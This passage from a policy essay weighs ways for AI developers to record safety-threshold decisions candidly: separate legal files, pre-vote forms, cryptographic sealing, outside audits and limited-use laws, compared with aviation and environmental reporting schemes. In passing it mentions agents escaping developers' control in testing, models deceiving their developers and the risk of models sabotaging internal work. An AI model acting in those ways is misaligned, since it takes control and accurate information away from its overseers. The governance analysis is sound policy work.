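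The court was probably right that companies will keep holding safety reviews, but it had less reason to assume the reviews will stay candid. Some cybersecurity lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed let security assessments go ahead but toned them down.

### Factories that audit themselves

State legislatures have tried something like the privilege that the federal judges refused. In 1993, Oregon passed the first law protecting companies' voluntary environmental audits, and about half the states followed with privilege laws, immunity laws or both. A privilege law lets a company keep its audit secret, while an immunity law waives penalties for violations that the company finds, reports and fixes. Companies generally can't use either to hide pollution data that they have to collect, and they lose the protection if they don't fix the problem. The federal Environmental Protection Agency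 (EPA) opposed the secrecy. In 1995, it offered lower penalties to companies that reported their own violations, but it didn't promise to keep their audits confidential.

Keeping audits secret seems to have made little difference. A 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that factories carried out audits at about the same rate whether or not their state had a law protecting the audits' secrecy. A larger 2008 study by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that factories were more likely to report their own violations to the EPA if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

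States chose whether to pass these laws, so the ones that did may have differed from the others in other ways. The studies also counted audits and reported violations, and neither measures how frankly auditors wrote. An inspector can check a violation against a permit or a water sample, but would have a harder time finding out that an AI evaluator thought the tests were too weak and decided not to write it down.

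### Banks and their supervisors

The rule for banks solves a narrower problem. Since 2006, a bank has been able to give a privileged document to its federal or state supervisor without losing the privilege against anyone else. If a bank's lawyer writes a frank memo about whether a lending program breaks the law, the bank can show it to an examiner without having to give it to borrowers who later sue.

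This rule removes only one reason for a bank to withhold information from its supervisor. The supervisor may still punish the bank for what it learns, so the rule doesn't offer the safety that pilots get from NASA. It also creates no new privilege, so if Congress extended it to AI developers, it would cover only the legal page of the threshold memo. Nobody seems to have measured whether banks have become more open with their supervisors, and outsiders would struggle to do so because bank examinations are confidential.

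### What the successful schemes have in common

| Scheme | What it protects | Who can't use it | What it leaves open | Did candor rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA reports | A person's account of an incident | The FAA | Crimes, accidents and evidence from elsewhere | Probably |
| Airline programs | An employee's report | The FAA, and usually the employer | Reckless or intentional violations, and discovery | Probably |
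| Accident-board reports | The Board's conclusions | Anyone suing for damages | The factual reports | Unknown |
| 2005 patient safety act | A hospital's safety analysis | Litigants and most authorities | Charts and other ordinary records | Reporting rose, for unclear reasons |
| England's safe space | What people tell investigators | Employers, regulators and families | The hospital's own records | Unknown |
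| Environmental audit laws | The audit, or the company from penalties | Regulators, and often litigants | Required data and unfixed violations | Immunity seems to help more than secrecy |
| Bank rule | Papers that were already privileged | Everyone except supervisors | Ordinary business records | Unknown |

Aviation has the best claim to success, and the evidence there most clearly supports the importance of who receives the reports. Pilots wouldn't report to the FAA, but they did report to NASA on similar terms. The environmental results seem to contradict this, since factories reported their own violations to an agency that issues fines, and did so more often after an inspection. Those factories may have expected another inspection to catch them anyway, whereas pilots whose mistakes went unnoticed and evaluators with doubts can keep quiet.

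All these schemes also allow access to other evidence of what happened. The FAA can use a controller's account, and a patient's family can get the chart. Victims therefore lose less, and the company can't hide a damaging fact by reporting it.

Excluding deliberate wrongdoing seems to matter less for getting people to report than for keeping the protection in place. A protection that looks like an amnesty draws opposition from people who can repeal it. Bond nearly ended the pilots' waiver because he thought people were abusing it, and the inspector general criticized the airline programs over the El Paso accident for much the same reason.

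### Why an AI developer is not an airline

NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of others. A report that an unnamed developer had raised its biological-weapons threshold shortly before a launch would be much harder to anonymize, because only a handful of companies have such thresholds and their launch dates are public. Inside the company, the evaluator's manager could probably guess who had written it.

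AI developers would also produce few reports to learn from. If ten developers each made four threshold decisions a year, they would write 40 memos, about as many reports as NASA receives in three hours. A small number can still be useful, since two similar reports were enough to expose the danger at Las Vegas, but nobody could look for broad patterns in 40 memos about different models. The comparison with aviation works better for incidents during testing, such as OpenAI's losses of control over its agents, because engineers at several companies could presumably learn a lot from one another's accounts.

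The largest difference from aviation is that AI executives would need protection for deliberate choices rather than mistakes. A pilot who drifts off her altitude didn't mean to, and she is on the plane herself. An executive who accepts a 3 percent risk of helping a serious attacker does so knowingly, and the risk falls mostly on other people. Her choice may well be reasonable, but she can't call it inadvertent. A law that protected her reasons unless she had been reckless wouldn't reassure her much, because victims' families would accuse her of recklessness. If it protected them even then, it would cover the conduct that punitive damages exist to punish.

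Facts and analysis are also harder to separate in a threshold decision. A crash leaves wreckage and radar records, and a hospital error usually leaves a chart, so investigators can keep their discussions private without hiding what happened. When an executive raises a threshold, much of what happened is her judgment that certain reasons were good enough. Under a rule modeled on the hospitals' act, the families might get every test result and still be unable to find out why anyone thought the results were acceptable.

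## Which record-keeping designs would keep an AI developer's reasons honest?

A developer can choose how it keeps its records even though it can't copy the pilots' reporting system, and most of the options don't need a new law. It could keep legal advice in a separate file, make the team fill in a fixed form before the vote, seal each record with a date, or let an outsider read it in confidence. Legislators could also limit how opponents use the record in court. Each design solves a different problem, and a company could combine them.

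### Five tests

A good record should pass five tests:

- The team writes it before the decision. People who explain themselves afterwards mostly look for arguments that they were right.
- It contains doubt and dissent, such as the invented memo's range of 1 to 10 percent and the evaluator's objection.
- Someone independent can check it against the test results and the memories of the people involved.
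- It survives a lawsuit. A company that expects to face one would still write the record frankly and keep it, and could show it to a jury.
- Injured people lose little by it. The attack victims' families should still be able to prove what happened and recover compensation.

The last two tests conflict. A memo that no court could see would be very safe to write, but keeping it from the courts might harm the families.

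### Legal advice in a separate file

Under this design, the safety team writes a technical rationale that it expects outsiders to read, and the lawyers keep their advice in a separate document. Only the legal page of the threshold memo would go into the lawyers' file.

A judge would probably have divided the memo the same way, so the company loses very little protection. It can then use the technical file in its defense and show it to evaluators, regulators and future teams without waiving privilege.

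The separation works only if lawyers don't control the technical file. They can suggest changes, such as marking a guess as a guess, but the evaluator should decide the final wording of her objection. The company should also save every draft, so that anyone who doubts the final version can see what changed.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic already writes regular Risk Reports, which are something like a technical file. It intends them to be "direct, candid, and informative" and gives the unredacted versions to at least 200 employees. It could hardly claim that so many people needed to read legal advice. When outside reviewers see a report, Anthropic may withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it must keep back to protect its legal rights. Legal advice would presumably qualify. The company expects such redactions to be uncommon and says it wouldn't redact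 something merely because it was sensitive.

In 2024, Anthropic also published an admission much like the evaluator's objection. Some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, as an internal report had recorded. The company added that it thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model was low. A lawyer could quote the admission, but it also identifies a specific problem the next team can fix.

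OpenAI divides its documents differently, with a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how it meets its legal duties and a Preparedness Framework that sets out its own approach to severe risks. The legal department decides which updates the governance framework needs and oversees them, which is reasonable for a compliance document. But separating the documents would achieve little if the same lawyers also wrote the reasons for a new threshold.

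In the earlier example with invented numbers, a developer expected to pay $3.00 million if it wrote no memo. It expected to pay $3.12 million if it wrote a candid memo that sometimes helped its defense, assuming a 60 percent chance that the memo would lead to punitive damages if an attack happened. Suppose that careful wording and a written answer to the dissent lower that chance to 50 percent, and that in half of the remaining cases the memo still persuades the jury that the company was careful. After an attack, the developer would then pay $500 million half the time, $300 million a quarter of the time and $150 million a quarter of the time, or $362.5 million on average. With a 0.8 percent chance of harm, the expected cost is $2.90 million, which is less than the cost of writing no memo.

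Writing the memo now costs slightly less than writing nothing, and this holds as long as the chance of punitive damages is below about 55 percent. Nobody has measured whether better wording would lower the chance that far with real juries, although Viscusi's mock jurors did respond to how lawyers presented a company's analysis.

Keeping separate files does not make the team record its reasons before the decision or mention its doubts. A technical file could still consist of a single page of reassuring test results.

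### A form to complete before the vote

A fixed form makes omissions easier to see. Nobody notices that a memo lacks a paragraph on rejected options, but anyone can see an empty box. For the new biological-weapons threshold, the form might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What else did you consider? | Keeping the old threshold until the second round of tests ends. This would delay the release by about six weeks. |
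| How confident are you? | Our best guess is a 3 percent chance of decisive help to a serious attacker within a year. Anything from 1 to 10 percent wouldn't surprise us. |
| Who disagrees, and why? | One evaluator. "I think the testers made too little effort. I would wait." |
| What did you do about it? | The executive paid for a second round, with results due in five weeks. |
| What else is pressing on the decision? | A competitor plans to release on the 14th. |
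| What would change your mind? | If the model helps novices get past a failed step in more than 2 of 20 trials, we return to the old threshold. |

The committee can't vote until someone has answered every question on the form. The evaluator writes her own objection. An answer of "nobody disagrees" has to list the people asked.

The last answer is probably the most valuable, because outsiders can check it without knowing what anyone was thinking. If novices succeed in 5 of the 20 trials, the company needs to either go back to the old threshold or fill out a new form with new reasons.

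The families would lose nothing, because they could quote the form in court as easily as the memo. But the form would also show that the executive read the objection and acted on it.

OpenAI and Anthropic already do parts of this. OpenAI says it documents why a model's risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. If the leaders rejected a recommendation, it and their written answer would fill most of the form.

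Anthropic asks its staff to look for weaknesses in each Risk Report. Their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, before the two approve the report. The comments then go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. Staff objections can therefore reach the people in charge, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to answer them.

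One rule already comes close to covering the question about competitors. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models would pose the risk anyway, it must explain how that comparison affected its judgment. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the report. But the rule concerns how capable and well protected the competitors' models are, so a report could follow it without mentioning that one of them planned to launch on the 14th.

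Threshold changes follow a different process, in which Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log what changed. The log entry for July 8, 2026, on the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, is much more informative than the one-line reason the company gave for its biological-weapons threshold in May. In internal discussions, someone had asked whether a model would cross the AI research threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing, but would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic decided that it wouldn't, explained why, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company didn't state in the entry whether anyone disagreed or what would make it change the threshold back.

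Among recent proposals, the one by Kierans and colleagues comes closest to the form. They want the AI risk guidelines of NIST, the US standards agency, to require companies to document how and why they trade risks against other goals. They also want guidance on how to avoid overlooking inconvenient facts.

A form can discourage honesty if an answer has automatic consequences. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues that it will be easier for Anthropic to be honest now that its reports only have to describe the risk, whereas under the old policy they had to show that the company had met a standard. Similarly, if any estimate above 2 percent on the form forced the company to delay its launch, the team could feel pressure to write 1.9. But if no answer has consequences, the team has little reason to fill in the form carefully. A reasonable compromise would be to send the decision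 to the board when the estimate is high, instead of automatically delaying the launch.

### Sealing the record

A date typed on the form proves little, because someone could have typed it after the attack. Sealing solves this with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can practically rebuild the file from the string or make a second file that produces the same string.

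Before the vote, the team would calculate the form's fingerprint and send only the fingerprint to an outside timestamping service. A judge or auditor who later obtains the form can recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the timestamped one. A match proves that this exact text existed before the vote.

The team needs to add random characters to the file before calculating its fingerprint, because so much of a form is predictable. Without them, someone who knew everything on the form except the risk estimate could calculate the fingerprint for each percentage from 1 to 100 and see which one matched. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the two properties a company would want: the fingerprint reveals nothing about the file, and the company can't later substitute another file.

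Engineers who design logs for AI agents have already addressed who should hold the fingerprint. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if a company runs its own log, outsiders still have to trust the company. *AuditWeave* (2026) explains that someone who controls the storage could change an old entry and then recalculate every fingerprint after it. An outside service that already holds the original fingerprints would expose the change.

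Anthropic publishes fingerprints on a large scale, though not for safety decisions. Anthropic uses its models to look for security flaws in other people's software, and it lists a fingerprint for each flaw it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can check the details when it publishes them. It had listed 7,349 by November 2, 2026. But the dates on the list come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the fingerprint, so an outsider who doesn't trust the company can rely only on when the fingerprint became public.

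Anthropic's rule that a withdrawn entry's fingerprint stays on the list, with a note that the entry was withdrawn, would also be useful for safety decisions. Without such a rule, a developer could seal two forms, one with a risk estimate of 3 percent and the other with 0.1 percent, then produce whichever looked better after an attack. In the agent log that *Mandato* (2026) proposes, each entry contains the previous entry's fingerprint, so nobody can remove one without detection. A public list with one numbered entry per decision would offer much the same protection.

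A sealed record works well as evidence in a lawsuit. In the European Union, a timestamp from an approved provider creates a legal presumption that the date is right and the file is unchanged. American federal courts have accepted written certificates to authenticate electronic copies since 2017, and experts usually prepare these by comparing fingerprints. But sealing doesn't protect the form from discovery, and it makes destroying the form riskier because the fingerprint proves it existed. The company also has to keep the file, since a fingerprint can't replace it. It could deposit a copy with an outside custodian, but the families could subpoena the custodian.

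The main benefit of a seal for outsiders is that they can tell which reasons came first. A seal could have supplied the dated draft missing for OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion. But a team can seal a false reason as easily as a true one. *AuditWeave* acknowledges that its system shows what someone recorded but assumes they recorded it honestly.

### Letting an outsider read it

An auditor can look for what the form leaves out. She could read it in the week of the vote and ask the evaluator and the executive separately what settled the matter. If both mention the competitor's release date and the form doesn't, she has found an omission that even a careful reader of the form would miss. She can report, without publishing the form, that the company's stated reasons don't match its records.

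In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed proposal for such audits. They want auditors to examine how a company makes safety decisions as well as how its models behave. Auditors would see decision records, interview staff and review major events such as releases. To find out whether a company was withholding something, auditors could check random samples of its logs, compare its public documents with its private ones, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. If the company refused access without a good reason, they would count that against it, as financial auditors do.

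In their proposal, Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and acknowledge that the top two aren't yet feasible. At the lowest level, which is about the best anyone does today, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest could they rule out serious deception. Letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries, because auditors who want to be hired again have a financial reason to be lenient.

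*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar division for models that companies use internally, with summaries for the public and sensitive details shared in confidence with auditors and regulators. It cites Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a research group that tests AI models. Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents about the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and answered questions in writing and in person. Existing documents are better evidence than ones a company writes for its reviewers, because the staff who wrote them were trying to inform one another.

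Companies often object that access endangers their secrets, which is a strong argument for protecting the model itself but a much weaker one for withholding the reasons for a decision. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), governance documents pose relatively little security risk, though disclosing them can hurt a company's reputation. The threshold form might need a few technical lines blacked out. The company's internal auditors could read the whole form, but they work for the executive whose reasons they would be checking.

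Anthropic has promised limited outside review. Reviewers would comment publicly on its reasoning and redactions, and neither the reviewing organization nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in the company. But a review is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Reviewers can also receive the report as late as a week after the board does, when the chief executive has already approved it, though Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees a report. About once a year, another outside organization is supposed to check whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

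An audit leaves the company more exposed in court. A confidentiality agreement doesn't stop the families from subpoenaing the auditor, and if she agreed with the evaluator, they would have two warnings to show the jury instead of one. A company worried about this might ask her to report by phone, as lawyers often ask investigators to do after a data breach. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors and researchers, who might otherwise be afraid to publish a critical finding, but not for the developer's own records. An audit doesn't weaken injured people's claims, and it may give them a useful witness.

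### A law that limits how opponents can use the record

A legislature could require developers to complete and seal a decision form before releasing a model or changing a threshold. The regulator and approved auditors could read the form, but nobody could use it in a lawsuit over harm caused by the decision to prove that the company was liable or deserved punitive damages. A company with no form, or a late one, would pay a penalty and get no protection for anything it had written instead.

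After the attack, the families would still get the test results and the staff's ordinary messages, and they could ask the executive under oath how high she had thought the risk was. But they couldn't show the jury the form with the 3 percent figure on it. If she testified that she had thought the risk was negligible, a sensible law would let them use the form to contradict her. The company would lose its protection if it used the form in its own defense or had filled out the form dishonestly.

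A single state would have trouble passing an effective version of this protection. When a federal court hears a claim under state law, it generally follows the state's rules on privilege but uses federal rules to decide what evidence a jury may see. California would therefore probably have to write the protection as a privilege, and courts elsewhere might not honor it. A federal law would avoid the problem.

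Several recent proposals resemble parts of this law:

- *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that the EU's rules on reporting AI incidents borrow from its aviation rules. Those combine a duty to report with protection for people who report honest mistakes, and remove names from the reports.
- *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that governments could keep developers' incident reports confidential, share anonymous lessons with other companies, and offer legal protection to encourage reporting.
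- *FLARE-AI* (2026) discusses legal protection for outside researchers who report flaws in AI systems in good faith.

All three concern incidents or flaws, and a threshold decision is neither. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes, for example, that California law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require that harm has already happened, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A company that raised a threshold for bad reasons would therefore have nothing to report until harm occurred.

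*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes much further than limited-use protection, because it would shield the company as well as the document. A developer that submitted to private oversight would be immune from negligence and similar claims when a user misused its model. In a weaker version, courts would presume that the developer wasn't liable, but plaintiffs could try to prove otherwise. The invented attack involves this kind of misuse, so under full immunity the families would probably recover nothing from the company for negligence. Under limited-use protection, they could still bring that claim, but they couldn't use the document as evidence for it.

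Brundage and colleagues are wary of shields like this. They think the case for one is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions couldn't have prevented. But they warn that giving companies broad immunity in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Written before the decision? | Doubt and dissent? | Independent check? | Survives a lawsuit? | What injured people lose |
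|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate files | Not necessarily | Only if staff volunteer them | Easier, since sharing waives nothing | Mostly | Almost nothing |
| Decision form | Yes | The form asks for them | Only of whether it is complete | Yes, but opponents can quote it | Nothing |
| Sealing | Proves it | No effect | Only of the date and wording | Yes | Nothing |
| Auditor access | Only if the auditor comes early | Interviews may reveal more | Yes | Adds another exhibit | Nothing |
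| Limited-use law | Yes, if the law demands it | Less reason to omit them | Yes | Yes | The form as evidence |

The invented numbers show a trade-off that is missing from this table. Suppose the limited-use law keeps the jury from seeing the form at all, so the form neither hurts nor helps the company. If an attack happens, the company pays $300 million, as it would have without a record. But filling in the form cuts the chance of an attack from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, so the expected cost falls from $3.00 million to $2.40 million. A company with no form expects to pay $4.00 million if the $1 million penalty for not having one is certain.

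Lawmakers might add an exception that lets the families use the form if a judge finds signs of recklessness. If the exception applies in a fifth of attacks and the jury adds $200 million in those cases, the average bill is $340 million and the expected cost is $2.72 million.

| | No record | Candid record | The most it would pay to halve the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memo | $3.00 million | $3.12 million | $1.56 million |
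| Separate files | $3.00 million | $2.90 million | $1.45 million |
| Limited-use law with an exception | $4.00 million | $2.72 million | $1.36 million |
| Limited-use law without one | $4.00 million | $2.40 million | $1.20 million |

The last column is for a company that has the candid record and is considering another safeguard that would cut the risk from 0.8 to 0.4 percent. The company will pay less for that safeguard under designs that make the record safer to write.

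The law's protection harms the families only if the company would have written the candid record even without the law, in which case they lose up to $200 million in punitive damages. Otherwise, they would have had no record to show the jury anyway. The case for the law therefore depends on how strong the chilling effect is, and nobody has measured that for AI companies.

### Would protection hide negligence?

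An executive who ignored a clear warning could benefit most from a limited-use law. Supporters can reply that the test results, messages and witnesses remain available, and that the regulator can read the form and impose fines. That reply is weaker for a threshold decision than for a plane crash, because much of the dispute over a threshold decision is about the reasons themselves.

An exception for recklessness helps, but it brings back some of the original fear, because an engineer filling in the form can't know whether a judge will one day call the decision reckless. In the table, the exception adds $320,000 to the expected cost of candor, but candor still costs less than having no record. The objection therefore doesn't rule out the law, but it is a strong reason to try the other designs before asking injured people to give up evidence.

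### Would the form become a ritual?

After 20 decisions, the team may be copying its answers from the previous form. It could fill the dissent box with mild objections that nobody holds and reuse whatever estimate was last approved. Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that their own proposal could become "a checkbox exercise".

Checking the forms against what happened later would help keep the reasons honest. An auditor could take ten old forms and see how often the event named under "What would change your mind?" occurred, and whether anyone reopened the decision when it did. She could also look for text copied from one form to another. If no form in two years had delayed a launch, led to another test or changed a safeguard, the company would be wasting its staff's time.

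These checks are better at catching laziness than insincerity. A clever manager can name a condition that will never arise, such as novices succeeding in all 20 trials. An auditor who knows the subject would probably notice, but few people know enough about both biological weapons and AI testing. Many of them work for the companies or want to.

Even a dull form can be worth the trouble, however. Karnofsky found that writing Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards meant collecting information from many people, and that this gave the company a much better idea of where it was weakest. That benefit doesn't depend on anyone reading the report.

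### Would the real discussion happen somewhere else?

The committee could talk frankly over lunch, settle the matter, and then fill in the form with whatever looks best. None of the five designs can prevent this, and it is tempting because it can cost less than keeping a candid record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frank talk produces half the benefit of a candid record, lowering the chance of an attack to 0.9 percent. With only a bland form on file, the bill stays at $300 million, so the expected cost is $2.70 million. That is less than the expected cost of a candid record with separate files, and slightly less than that of one under a limited-use law with an exception. A candid record is cheaper than the unrecorded talk only under the full protection.

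The company could let the committee talk freely, then require each member to write down separately, before the vote, the reason that mattered most to her. Members who wanted to hide the influence of the competitor's date would have to agree on a false story, and any of them could later reveal the agreement to an auditor or a court. A committee of seven would therefore find a pretext harder to maintain than a committee of two would.

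It wouldn't help if all seven wanted the same launch date and none thought of that preference as a reason. It also wouldn't help an evaluator who keeps quiet because her manager sits on the committee. Sending her objection straight to the board or an auditor might help, but only if she believed it would stay confidential.
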